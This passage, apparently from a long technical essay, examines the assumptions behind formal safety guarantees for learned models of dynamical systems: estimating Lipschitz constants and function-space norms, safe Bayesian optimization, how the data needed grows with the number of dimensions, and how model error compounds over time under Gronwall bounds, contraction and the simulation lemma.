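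*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) derives an explicit sample size for the worst case, in which the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point and the sample must include two points close to it on opposite sides. The probability that the sample lacks such a pair falls exponentially with the number of samples, but much more slowly when the function has more input variables. Any such result has to assume that the steep region has some minimum width, which replaces an assumption about the slope with one about how quickly the slope can change.

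*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) bounds the probability that a new sample violates the estimate. By its formula, 461 samples are enough for 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of new samples would violate it. This bound is useful, but it does not rule out a dip that occupies less than 1% of the sampled region.

Recent papers disagree about how much to trust these estimates. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) treats the steepest slope on a finite grid as a certified upper bound under "mild density assumptions", and subtracts the chance of error from its overall confidence. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes the constant is known, citing the many methods for estimating it. If the constant comes from such a method, the deterministic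 guarantee is only as certain as the estimate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls the estimated constant "critical prior knowledge" but suggests extracting it from recorded data with extreme value statistics. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) calls a guaranteed upper bound intractable without further regularity assumptions and approximates the constant from data.

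### Assuming a bound on a function-space norm

Gaussian process regression uses a different form of the smoothness assumption. At every input, it gives a central estimate of an unknown function and a width σ. The user picks a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. Each kernel defines a space of functions, and each function in the space has a norm, a number that grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged. If the true function lies in the space and its norm is at most B, then with high probability it stays within β × σ of the central estimate at every input, where β is B plus a term for the noise. Assuming that the true function lies in the space is one form of the Bayesian assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses.

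SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for tuning controllers on real machines, relies on this result to try only settings it can show to be safe. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of replaced the theoretical β with a convenient constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

The correct formula requires a value for B, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from realistic engineering knowledge. The norm has many exact expressions, for example as a limit over finer and finer sets of points or in terms of the function's frequencies, but none relates it to facts an engineer would have, such as a maximum force or speed. The expressions that a computer can evaluate at finitely many points give only lower bounds on the norm, just as observed slopes give only lower bounds on L.

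Their experiments show what a wrong value costs. They generated 100 functions with norm 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, asking for 99% safety:

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
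| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

When B is set to a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate stays under 1%. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and for the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. Choosing a large B doesn't solve the problem, because at twice the true value two-thirds of the runs could not explore at all. Fiedler and colleagues also write that users have no way to judge what a cautious value would be.

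LoSBO is their repair. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing promising settings but decides safety by a simpler rule. Let y be a measured value, E the largest possible noise, h the safety threshold and L the Lipschitz constant. A new setting at distance d is safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h.

If a measurement gives 1.0, with an error bound of E = 0.2, a safety threshold of h = 0 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 4, then every setting within 0.2 of the measured one is safe. The true value at the measured setting is at least 0.8, and it can fall by at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 over that distance. The guarantee is deterministic and holds however badly the Gaussian process fits.

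LoSBO replaces one unknown constant, the norm, with another, the Lipschitz constant L. In the LoSBO experiments, Fiedler and colleagues had the target function, so they could compute its Lipschitz constant on a fine grid and add 10%. They tested the algorithm with wrong kernels and length scales but not with a wrong L, so the absence of safety violations doesn't show what an error in L would do. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as norms. It extends the approach of *PACSBO* (2024), estimating the norm from data and proving safety for the resulting algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues reject learning either constant by trial where no violation is acceptable, because the trials themselves would have to be safe.

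They prefer L because people can understand it. L limits how fast one quantity changes with another, which engineers often know something about. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also prefers L as the more intuitive assumption. Being easy to understand is a good reason to choose L for a machine, but a weaker one for systems whose sensitivities nobody knows.

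### Contacts, switches and thresholds

All of this assumes that a finite constant exists. Even the water tank has one only because the measured region starts at level 1, where the slope of √x is 0.5. The slope is 5 at level 0.01 and infinite when the tank is empty.

Fiedler and colleagues note that their proof also works under a weaker assumption, which replaces L × d with any known, continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero. For the tank, √d works at every level down to empty. The weaker assumption gives looser bounds. At a distance of 0.05, F can differ from its measured value by up to 0.22, compared with 0.025 when L = 0.5.

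No premise of this form covers a jump. Suppose a float switch opens a second inlet when the water reaches 2.24 and adds 0.5 to the inflow. The measured slope across the switch is about 5 when measurements are 0.1 apart, about 50 when they are 0.01 apart, and about 500 when they are 0.001 apart. Slopes that keep growing as the spacing shrinks suggest a jump, but only if someone measures on both sides of it. Dry friction in a pendulum's pivot also causes a jump, because it pushes against the motion with constant strength and reverses direction when the velocity changes sign.

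Contact produces very steep slopes in models that predict one step ahead. Suppose a ball is falling at 5 metres per second and the model uses steps of 0.01 seconds. A ball that starts the step 5.1 centimetres above the floor is still falling at the end of it, while one that starts at 4.9 centimetres has hit the floor and may be rising at 4 metres per second. The 2-millimetre difference in height changes the predicted velocity by 9 metres per second, a slope of 4,500. Even if L were only 4,500, keeping the uncertainty in velocity to 0.01 metres per second would require a measurement within about 2 micrometres of every height, and closer pairs of heights on either side of 5 centimetres give even steeper slopes.

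*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robotics paper, proves that a learned safety score varies smoothly if the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics times a discount factor is below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant would have to be below about 1.01. The paper notes that physical contact may make the constant high and the smoothness bound weak, and that the condition need not hold at all for the internal states of a learned world model.

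In biology, even choosing a measure of distance is a problem. The DNA-screening example of Dalrymple and colleagues needs a model that relates molecular structure to disease. Sickle-cell disease results from a change of one letter in a gene, the smallest possible difference between two sequences. An assumption that limits how much the effect can change per letter would therefore have to allow almost any effect, which would make it useless.

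Laws and funding rules deliberately create jumps. "Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals" re-examines a 2007 study of American counties on either side of a cutoff for help in applying to Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children. The original study found a large effect on child mortality. The cutoff is known, so the re-analysis could treat each side separately, but it still needed a limit on how sharply the relationship between mortality and the variable that decides eligibility could curve. The uncertainty was much larger than originally reported, unless that relationship was assumed to be almost a straight line.

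### Supplying the premise and testing it

Engineers often know things about a system that their recordings don't show. The outflow of a tank follows a known law, so they can calculate the largest slope in a region from the lowest level in it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, also suggest high-fidelity simulations as a source of such knowledge, and leave it to practitioners to judge each case. Design documents can show where many jumps occur. If they give the height of the float switch, the engineer can split the region at 2.24 and apply the nearest-sample bound on each side, using only measurements from that side. The proof would still fail if the region contained a switch that nobody had documented.

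One of Zhou and colleagues' test cases is a line of automated and human-driven cars, in which a small change in speed must not grow as it passes from car to car. Physics gives the smoothness constants for how position follows from speed, but it provides little information about how abruptly a person brakes, and Zhou and colleagues treat the rule governing the human drivers' responses as unknown. In the simulations a standard formula stands in for the drivers, so a constant exists, but for real drivers someone would have to estimate it.

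The method also builds in a safety margin by checking that a measure of disturbance shrinks at every step by an extra amount that covers the model error ε. Under a strong simulated disturbance, the original controller amplified speed changes by a factor of 4.6 from one car to the next, while the verified controller kept the factor at 0.993.

A margin of this kind can still hold when the assumption behind it is moderately wrong. In the tank example, the nearest-sample bound of 0.10 assumed that F has slopes of at most 0.5. The spiked tank with L = 1 violates that assumption, but its inflow never differs from the model's by more than 0.10, so a proof for the whole family still covers it. The proof would not cover a tank with spikes twice as high.

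Assuming a larger L_F protects against more spikes but weakens the guarantee the engineer can prove. The fastest-filling tank in the family settles at 2.40 with L_F = 0.5, at 2.64 with L_F = 2, and with L_F = 10 at about 4.1, far above the region the engineer measured.

Stating the premise explicitly also lets critics test it. They can look for a pair of measurements with a steeper slope than the premise allows, concentrating on states where they suspect a contact or a threshold. *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) turns the lower limit from data into a formal test, which can reveal that an analyst's smoothness bound is too small. A premise that survives a determined search deserves more confidence than an untested one, although the search cannot prove it.

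When a model depends on many constants, *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) recommends varying each one to see which control the final bound. Experts can then investigate those and accept the rest largely as they are. The paper also warns that the bound can jump as a constant changes, so a small correction to one constant may overturn a safety conclusion.

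## How the data needed grows with the number of dimensions

Even with the right Lipschitz constant, the engineer needs measurements that lie close enough together to give a useful bound. The number required depends mostly on how many variables the state has.

### Counting the measurements

Suppose each of d state variables ranges from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the error F − F̂ is at most 0.1 everywhere. The error changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Assume, generously, that the measurements contain no noise and the model matches all of them exactly.

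The nearest-sample bound then limits the error to 0.1 at every state within 0.1 of a measurement. Those states form a box 0.2 wide. Ten boxes cover each axis, with measurements at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9, so the whole region takes 10ᵈ measurements.

| State variables | Measurements for an error of 0.1 | Error bound from a million measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.1 |
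| 12 | 1 trillion | 0.33 |
| 72 | 10⁷² | 1 |

A trillion measurements would take about 32 years at one per millisecond. The last row has 72 variables, as many as the six coupled quadrotors that Shen and Chou analysed from known equations. With that many variables, a million measurements give no stronger guarantee than one at the centre, because the region has 2⁷² corners and a box narrower than the region can contain only one of them.

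Doubling the Lipschitz constant or halving the tolerance multiplies the number of measurements needed by 2ᵈ, which is 4 for two variables and 4,096 for twelve. A model error of up to 0.05 at the measured points has the same effect, because it uses up half the tolerance.

A grid also requires the engineer to start the system at any chosen state. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that methods based on Lipschitz constants can give deterministic guarantees from finitely many samples, but require initialising the system repeatedly. This is feasible for a pendulum released from a hundred different states, but not for a hospital that would have to be reset a million times.

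Random systems need even more data. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that its estimates of such a system improve at the rate n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 100,000 times as much data for two variables and 10¹⁵ times as much for twelve. The paper's estimate of the Lipschitz constant improves at the same rate, so the data needed to learn this premise also grows with the dimension. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) works from noisy observations, but it still needs an upper bound on the constant, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

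### Why better placement does not help

In this example, no arrangement needs fewer measurements than the grid. The box of states within 0.1 of a measurement has volume 0.2ᵈ and the region has volume 2ᵈ, so fewer than 10ᵈ measurements cannot cover the region. Some state then lies more than 0.1 from every measurement, and the true system may have a spike there, more than 0.1 high, that the measurements miss.

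Choosing each measurement based on the earlier ones does not help either. Suppose the model is perfect, so every measurement shows zero error, and the method certifies it after n points. If the error instead had a spike in a gap between those points, the method would choose the same points, measure the same zeros and issue the same certificate, which would be false.

Random placement fails for a similar reason. With 10ᵈ boxes and fewer than half that many measurements, at least half the boxes contain no measurement, so the measurements miss a spike in a randomly chosen box at least half the time.

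*Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions* (Krieg, 2018) uses an older result about classes of functions that are closed under averaging and under a change of sign. For such a class, the smallest worst-case error that n measurements can guarantee is the height of the tallest function in the class that is zero at all n points, with the points placed as well as possible. The proof has to rule out such a spike between the measured points, so a harmless tank with no spike needs as many measurements as a tank with one.

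Verifying some properties doesn't require accuracy everywhere. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) counts the trajectories needed to certify that a system is stable from a distance R down to a distance ε from its equilibrium. This count grows only with the logarithm of R/ε, whereas a plain count grows like (R/ε)ᵈ in d dimensions, so reducing ε adds relatively few trajectories. But the paper's count also contains the factor 3ᵈ⁺¹, which is 1.6 million for twelve variables, and a second factor that grows exponentially with d.

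### Assuming a smoother system

Many physical systems have no sharp points like the tip of a spike. If the engineer can assume that the slopes of F also change gradually, fewer measurements are enough. For functions on a cube of side 1 whose slopes along each axis are at most 1, Krieg finds that the number needed for accuracy ε grows like (d/ε)ᵈ. If all derivatives up to some even order r are at most 1, it grows like (√d × ε^(−1/r))ᵈ, apart from a constant inside the brackets. For a tolerance of 0.01, the factor inside the brackets that depends on ε falls from 100 to 10 when r = 2 and to about 3 when r = 4, but the exponent is still d.

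The optimal method takes a small cluster of measurements around each grid point, uses the differences between them to estimate slopes and higher derivatives, and extends the estimate to the surrounding box. Mathiesen and colleagues used a similar method to cover the pendulum with eight boxes, but they calculated the slopes from the pendulum's equation instead of estimating them from measurements.

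Novak and Woźniakowski (2009) proved in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions even when the function is infinitely smooth. A two-variable example shows why. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and we measure a function at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The function xy is zero at all three points but equals 1 at (1, 1), and none of its derivatives of any order exceeds 1. The function −xy fits the same data but equals −1 at (1, 1), so any prediction there is wrong by at least 1 for one of the two functions.

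Moving the three points doesn't help. Functions of the form a + bx + cy + exy have four coefficients, and three measurements impose three linear conditions on them, so some nonzero function of this form is zero at all three points. If we scale it so that its largest value is 1, all its derivatives are at most 1 as well.

With d variables there are 2ᵈ coefficients, so with fewer than 2ᵈ measurements the worst-case error is 1, no better than predicting zero everywhere without measuring anything. On a cube of side 1, the threshold is lower, 2^⌊d/2⌋, but still exponential in d. The result also holds for other linear measurements, such as averages over a region.

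For any fixed number of variables d, the error eventually falls faster than any inverse power of the number of measurements, but this fall may not begin until the number of measurements is exponential in d. The threshold is 4,096 measurements for twelve variables, which many laboratories could manage, and about 5 × 10²¹ for 72.

A stricter assumption removes the exponential growth. Vybíral (2013), in *Weak and quasi-polynomial tractability of approximation of infinitely differentiable functions*, divides each derivative by a factorial term and requires the sum for each order to be at most 1. For first derivatives, this means the largest slopes along all the axes add up to at most 1. If twelve variables mattered equally, F could change by at most 1/12 per unit of each.

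On a cube of side 1 with twelve variables, reaching an error of 0.1 then takes only 455 measurements, which can all lie in a tiny cluster at the centre. The method estimates the derivatives there and extrapolates to the rest of the cube.

The assumption is strong, since it lets measurements at one spot determine the function everywhere else. Estimating third derivatives from points so close together would also amplify even slight noise. As with a Lipschitz constant, data can refute the assumption but can't confirm it.

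### When the true system is itself a small network

Neural networks often predict well in hundreds of dimensions, which suggests that they benefit from some structure that Lipschitz constants and derivatives don't capture. Perhaps real vector fields resemble small networks, and assuming this would reduce the number of samples needed.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, studied the most favourable version of this idea. They assumed that the unknown function is exactly a ReLU network of known architecture, and asked how many samples any method needs to recover every such network to a given accuracy at every input.

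One of their examples is a network with 15 inputs, seven layers at most 45 units wide, about 11,000 parameters, and weights no larger than 2. By their formula, recovering it to within 1/1024 everywhere would take at least about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe.

The proof again uses spikes. A few ReLU units can build a bump that is zero outside a small box, and later layers can amplify it. If no sample falls inside the box, the samples are identical to those from a network that outputs zero everywhere. The bound holds even with adaptive and random sampling and unlimited computing time.

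Much of the sample count in this example comes from the amplification, which lets small weights produce very steep slopes. Stronger limits on the weights weaken the bound considerably. With six inputs, three layers, and squared weights that sum to at most 4 in each layer, the formula gives a minimum above one sample only when the tolerance is below about 0.002. The theorem is therefore no obstacle for networks with gentle slopes and coarse tolerances. It is also a worst-case result, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether most networks in the class are hard to recover or only a few.

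Their experiments suggest that missed spikes occur in practice. In 8,640 training runs, they trained networks on up to 100,000 samples to copy random "teacher" networks with one or three inputs. The largest error was clearly worse than the average. In one run with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the average was 0.00024, because the teacher had spikes between the samples.

According to statistical learning theory, the number of samples needed to keep the average error small grows only polynomially with the dimension. The two results are compatible because a spike hardly affects an average. A spike 0.1 high that fills one of the trillion boxes in the twelve-variable example adds less than one ten-millionth to the root-mean-square error, and the chance that any of a million random test states lands in that box is about one in a million. A model that misses the spike can therefore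 pass statistical tests and still violate a bound that must hold at every state.

Novak and Woźniakowski show that for infinitely smooth functions, the data needed still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions when both the derivatives and the error are measured as averages, so averaging alone does not make the problem easier. Networks are easier to learn on average because a limited number of weights describes them.

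### Nine million samples for two variables

Applied work already uses many samples for small systems. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to imitate an unknown system, then looks for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory and so proves that the system settles down. Its first test case, the Van der Pol oscillator, has two state variables and used nine million samples from a square 3 units wide.

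Nine million points on a grid in the two-variable square would lie 0.001 apart. In a six-variable region of the same width they would lie about 0.2 apart, and in twelve variables about 0.8. Keeping the original spacing with six variables would take about 7 × 10²⁰ points. The actual samples were random, and the largest gap among nine million random points in the square has a radius of roughly 0.002, about three times that of the largest gap in the grid.

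The proof for another test case, a wheeled robot that follows a path, shows how small the margin can be. The verifier proved that the Lyapunov function falls at a rate of at least 0.1 in the model. For the proof to carry over to the true system, the model error times 4.43 (the steepest slope of the Lyapunov function) has to stay below 0.1. The Lipschitz constants were 45 for the true system and 108 for the network, the largest gap between samples was 0.0001, and the largest error at a sample was 0.007. The bound on the model error is 45 × 0.0001 + 0.007 + 108 × 0.0001 = 0.0223, and multiplying by 4.43 gives 0.099. If the true system's Lipschitz constant were 50 instead of 45, the result would exceed 0.1 and the proof would fail.

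Although the region is only a two-dimensional disc of radius 0.8, covering it with gaps of 0.0001 takes at least 64 million points. If the samples must also cover the control input, which ranges from −5 to 5, the minimum is nearly 5 trillion. An engineer relying on such a proof should check the gap as carefully as the Lipschitz constants. The constant of 45 came from the slopes of the robot's true equations, which the learning algorithm was not supposed to know. The 2022 paper leaves the extension to high-dimensional systems for future work.

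### Known physics

Engineers avoid the counts above by assuming some structure that rules out most of the functions a Lipschitz constant allows, so they can model an aeroplane without gridding its state space.

For the pendulum, knowing the form of the equation greatly reduces the data needed. If the engineer knows that the velocity changes at the rate −k sin θ − αv, only k and α are unknown, and two exact measurements determine them. Measuring the pendulum at rest at 1 radian gives k, and measuring it as it passes through the bottom gives α. The seven-input spacecraft that Mathiesen and colleagues certified needs no samples, since the equations define the benchmark.

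The engineer now relies on the form of the equation where samples would otherwise be needed. That form can be checked against more measurements, and the laws of mechanics have passed such tests in many other systems. This record is the best reason to trust a physical equation at states where nobody has measured this particular pendulum. No comparable record exists for an equation that describes how patients respond to a hospital's scheduling system, so the evidence that its form is correct would be much weaker.

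### Few variables in each equation

Suppose a system has twelve state variables, but the rate of change of each depends on only three. The engineer can then fit twelve functions of three variables, which takes at most 12 × 10³ = 12,000 measurements instead of a trillion. Similarly, a function may vary only along a few directions. If the temperature of a hall depends only on the total output of its twelve radiators, ten measurements cover that one quantity. *Learning Non-Parametric Basis Independent Models from Point Queries via Low-Rank Methods* (2013) studies functions of this kind, because learning a function of many variables is intractable in general if we assume only that it is smooth.

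The new premise is a list of the variables or directions that matter. Experiments can add to the list but can't easily show that it is complete. One test is to vary each variable alone from a baseline and see whether the output changes. For the function xy with a baseline of x = y = 0, this test finds no effect from either variable, but setting both to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. Detecting such interactions requires varying variables together, and the data needed grows exponentially with the number of interacting variables.

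### Small components

Recent work that derives deterministic error bounds from sampled data appears to rely on decomposition for its largest systems. The 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues (a different group from that of the 2022 paper) verifies lines of 50 cars with 100 state variables, formations of 20 drones with 120, and chains of 50 inverters in small power grids with 150.

Each error bound covers only one component and whatever directly affects it. For a car, the variables are its own gap and speed, those of the car ahead, and an outside disturbance. If the disturbance is a single number, there are five variables, and a grid with ten points along each axis has 100,000 points. A drone has six variables of its own and six from the drone it follows, so a grid with ten points along each axis would need a trillion points. For comparison, training the certificates began with 30,000 pairs of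 states.

The method combines the components by giving each one a Lyapunov function and requiring that the weights of all influences on a component, including its own previous state, add up to less than 1. A disturbance then shrinks as it spreads. Components with identical dynamics and connections can share one certificate, so the verifier checks only one component of each type. With sharing, the method took about 1,100 seconds for both 10 and 50 cars. Training and verifying every component separately exceeded the four-hour limit for 50 cars, and even for six drones.

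The verifier can check the weights, but it assumes the map of connections is correct. If a human driver watches the brake lights two cars ahead, that adds a connection missing from the map, and the proof no longer covers that line of cars. The cars need not be identical, because another theorem covers a range of parameters after checks at its extremes, provided the dynamics depend linearly on the parameters and the Lyapunov functions are convex.

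Engineers can often tell which parts of a system are connected from its design, such as a power grid's wiring diagram. In an economy, they would have to infer the connections, and the AI system under examination could create new ones. For example, a trading system that starts buying in one market whenever prices fall in another links two markets that were independent in the data.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

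Sometimes the state has many variables but stays within a lower-dimensional part of the space. For example, recording two coordinates for each of six markers on a two-jointed arm gives twelve numbers per moment, but two joint angles determine them all, so the recorded positions lie on a two-dimensional surface. If the arm moves slowly enough for its velocity not to matter, about a hundred measurements may be enough instead of a trillion. Latent world models are meant to learn such a surface from images, but the encoder can introduce additional errors.

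The guarantee assumes that the system stays on or near the surface throughout the period it covers. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this assumption can be partly checked while the system runs. A monitor computes the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded one. Knuth and colleagues' planner enforces the assumption by planning only near its training data, so the robot can't use routes that nobody has sampled.

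When a monitor detects that the system has left the surface where the data lie, a safe response is still needed, and the model may be useless for finding one because it has no data there. If a link of the arm bends, for example, the markers leave the surface, and none of the measurements near the surface limits the model's error. The controller can also cause the system to leave the surface. Data recorded while a system is run one way cover the states reached that way, and a more capable AI system is likely to be useful partly because it takes the system to other states.

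## How model error grows with the time horizon

Even if measurements establish that the model error is at most ε throughout a region, a safety claim concerns whole paths, and the gap between the predicted and true paths can keep growing for as long as the system runs. How fast it grows depends on whether the system magnifies or damps small differences.

### Gronwall's bound

Start the true system and the model at the same state. Let x be the true state some time later, x̂ the model's state, and e the distance between them, which is the trajectory error. The two states move at velocities F(x) and F̂(x̂), and the difference between these splits into two parts:

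F(x) − F̂(x̂) = [F(x) − F̂(x)] + [F̂(x) − F̂(x̂)].

The first bracket compares the two vector fields at the same state, so its size is at most ε. The second compares the model with itself at two states a distance e apart, so its size is at most L × e, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. The error therefore obeys

de/dt ≤ ε + L × e.

At the start e is zero and only the model error contributes. Once e exceeds ε/L, the existing gap adds more to the growth than the model error does. Solving for the fastest possible growth gives Gronwall's bound, which carries the name of the mathematician Thomas Gronwall:

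e(T) ≤ (ε / L) × (exp(L × T) − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the bound is about 0.03 at T = 1 and about 110 at T = 5.

No better bound follows from ε and L alone, because a simple system attains this one. Let the model be F̂(x) = 2x and the true system F(x) = 2x + 0.01, with both starting at zero. The predicted state stays at zero, while the true state reaches 0.03 at T = 1 and 110 at T = 5.

Better data extend the horizon only slowly. If the engineer can tolerate a trajectory error of 0.1, the bound stays below it until T = 1.5. Cutting ε tenfold, to 0.001, extends this to about T = 2.7, and each further tenfold cut adds another 1.15 time units. With exact measurements on a grid, each tenfold cut requires a hundred times as many points for two state variables and a million times as many for six.

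The engineer can also split the velocity difference by comparing the two fields at the model's state instead of the true state. The error bound ε then has to hold only along the predicted path, which the engineer knows in advance, but L becomes the Lipschitz constant of the true system, so bounding it requires an assumption about that system's regularity. In the version above, software can bound L from the network's weights, but ε has to hold wherever the true path goes.

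For many systems Gronwall's bound is far too pessimistic. The pendulum from the first section has L = 1 if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. With ε = 0.01, the bound after ten time units is 220 radians, or 35 full turns. But friction removes energy from a real pendulum. If the swings are small and the model is wrong only about the acceleration, by at most 0.01, the error in the predicted angle never exceeds about 0.12 radians, however long the pendulum swings. The bound is loose because the Lipschitz constant limits how strongly the vector field varies without distinguishing variation that drives paths apart from variation that brings them together.

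### Contracting systems

If two identical water tanks start at different levels, the levels approach each other because the fuller tank drains faster. Between levels 1 and 2.25, net inflow falls by at least 1/3 for each unit rise in level, so a gap of e between the tanks shrinks at a rate of at least e/3.

A system is *contracting* with rate λ if the gap between any two of its paths shrinks at a rate of at least λ × e. When the model is contracting, the second bracket reduces the error instead of adding to it:

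de/dt ≤ ε − λ × e.

The gap can grow only until λ × e equals ε, so the trajectory error never exceeds ε/λ. With ε = 0.01 and a contraction rate λ of 2, the error stays below 0.005 at every T. For the tank, ε is 0.05 and λ is 1/3, so the limit is 0.15. The true tank settles at 2.25 and the model at about 2.10, so the actual error comes very close to the limit. Errors in the starting state also shrink, by a factor of exp(−λ × T).

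With several state variables, contraction often holds only for a suitable measure of distance. The straight-line distance between the states of two pendulums can grow during part of each swing, even though friction brings both to rest. A *contraction metric* weights the variables so that the weighted distance shrinks steadily. Converting the error limit back to straight-line distance multiplies it by a factor that depends on how unequal the weights are.

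### What feedback can do

Many systems are not contracting. A pendulum balanced upright falls over, and a drone with fixed thrust drifts away from its course. A controller can often change this. Take a system that obeys dx/dt = 2x + u, where u is the control. An engineer plans a path x\* with controls u\*, measures the state during the run, and applies u = u\* − 4(x − x\*). The gap between the true path and the plan then obeys

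de/dt ≤ ε + 2e − 4e = ε − 2e.

The model error that allowed a deviation of 110 at T = 5 now allows 0.005 at any time.

However, the corrections take the system away from the planned states and controls, where the model may be less accurate. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, include this effect in their bound. They train neural networks on noise-free data to represent the system's dynamics, a contraction metric and, for some systems, the controller. They trust the model only within a chosen distance of the training data, and bound its error there with the nearest-sample bound.

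Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the true system and the model. If the system is a distance e off the plan, the error bound rises by up to K × e. The controller's correction adds up to K × δ × e, where δ is the largest correction per unit of deviation. If ordinary distance serves as the metric, the result is

de/dt ≤ ε₀ − (λ − K(1 + δ)) × e,

where ε₀ bounds the model error along the plan itself. The contraction rate in the guarantee is therefore lower than the model's own rate λ. If K is too large, the rate becomes negative and the bound grows exponentially again. A learned metric multiplies the subtracted term by its conversion factor.

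This happens with the constants that Chou and colleagues report for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. The model's contraction rate is 0.09, K is 0.007, δ is 1.96 and the conversion factor is about 7.3. The subtracted term is then about 0.15, so the guaranteed rate is about −0.06. The bound on the tracking error therefore still grows with time, though slowly enough for a short flight.

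For a simulated rope with 22 state variables, the guaranteed rate stays positive, at about 0.02. But the rope's controller can apply corrections of up to 0.249, and these alone could add so much model error that the bound doesn't level off until about 0.5. Chou and colleagues checked the controller for deviations of up to 0.105. With these constants, the bound passes 0.105 within about 11 time units, so a plan for the rope has to finish before then.

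Their planner builds a path from short segments. It computes a tube around each segment that should contain the true path, and rejects the segment if the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted region. They compared it with planners that lacked one of these safeguards or used a cruder error bound. The table counts the runs in which the true system left the tube:

| Planner | Car, 4 state variables (50 tasks) | Quadrotor, 6 state variables (65 tasks) | Rope, 22 state variables (10 tasks) |
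|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error as ε, near the data | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error as ε, near the data | 0, with no plan found for 19 tasks | No plan found for any task | 6 |
| Largest training error as ε, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Nearest-sample bound, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

A single worst-case error bound ε for the whole trusted region was often too large to allow any plan, and for the rope it was still too small. The bound has to vary across the region, and the planner has to stay where the bound is valid.

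For the car and the quadrotor, the guarantee depends on five constants that Chou and colleagues estimated with the extreme value method described earlier. Each estimate is valid with probability 0.975, so the probability that all five are valid is about 0.88. The rope data consisted of 41,000 points around three demonstrated movements. A grid over 22 variables would need far more points, and 41,000 are enough only because the planner keeps the rope close to those movements.

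This method works for any system that some controller can stabilise, even one with fewer controls than state variables, such as the rope, which has only two controls. But the controller has to measure the deviation and reverse it faster than it grows, as a drone can do using its motors. In the DNA-screening example of Dalrymple and colleagues, no comparable correction exists once a dangerous molecule has left the laboratory and begun to spread.

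### Errors in probabilities

The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues define return probability distributions over the next state, so their error needs a different measure. Here ε is the largest difference, at any one step, between an event's true probability and the probability the model assigns to it. If a pump breaks with probability 0.001 at each step and the model gives this a probability of 0, ε is 0.001.

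The standard result about such errors is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. It bounds the difference between a policy's total reward in the model and its total reward in reality. Rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1 for each step into the future, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as an effective horizon. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the bound grows with the square of this horizon.

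Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the original bound is loose because it can count more misplaced probability than there is. They instead track the overlap, the probability that the two distributions have in common. The overlap starts at 1 and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it, so after n steps it is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The improvement is large over long horizons. If each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.999, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1,000. For ε = 0.01, the original lemma bounds the error at 9,990, which is more than the largest possible error, while the new bound is 909. Lobel and Parr also prove that no tighter bound exists. In their example, one system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leaves that state with probability ε at each step for one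 that gives no reward.

To turn this into a statement about safety, treat every unsafe state as one that the system can never leave. The probability of being in an unsafe state after n steps is then the probability of having entered one at any point. If a verifier proves that the model never becomes unsafe, all the overlapping probability is safe, so the true system is safe for n steps with probability at least

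(1 − ε)ⁿ.

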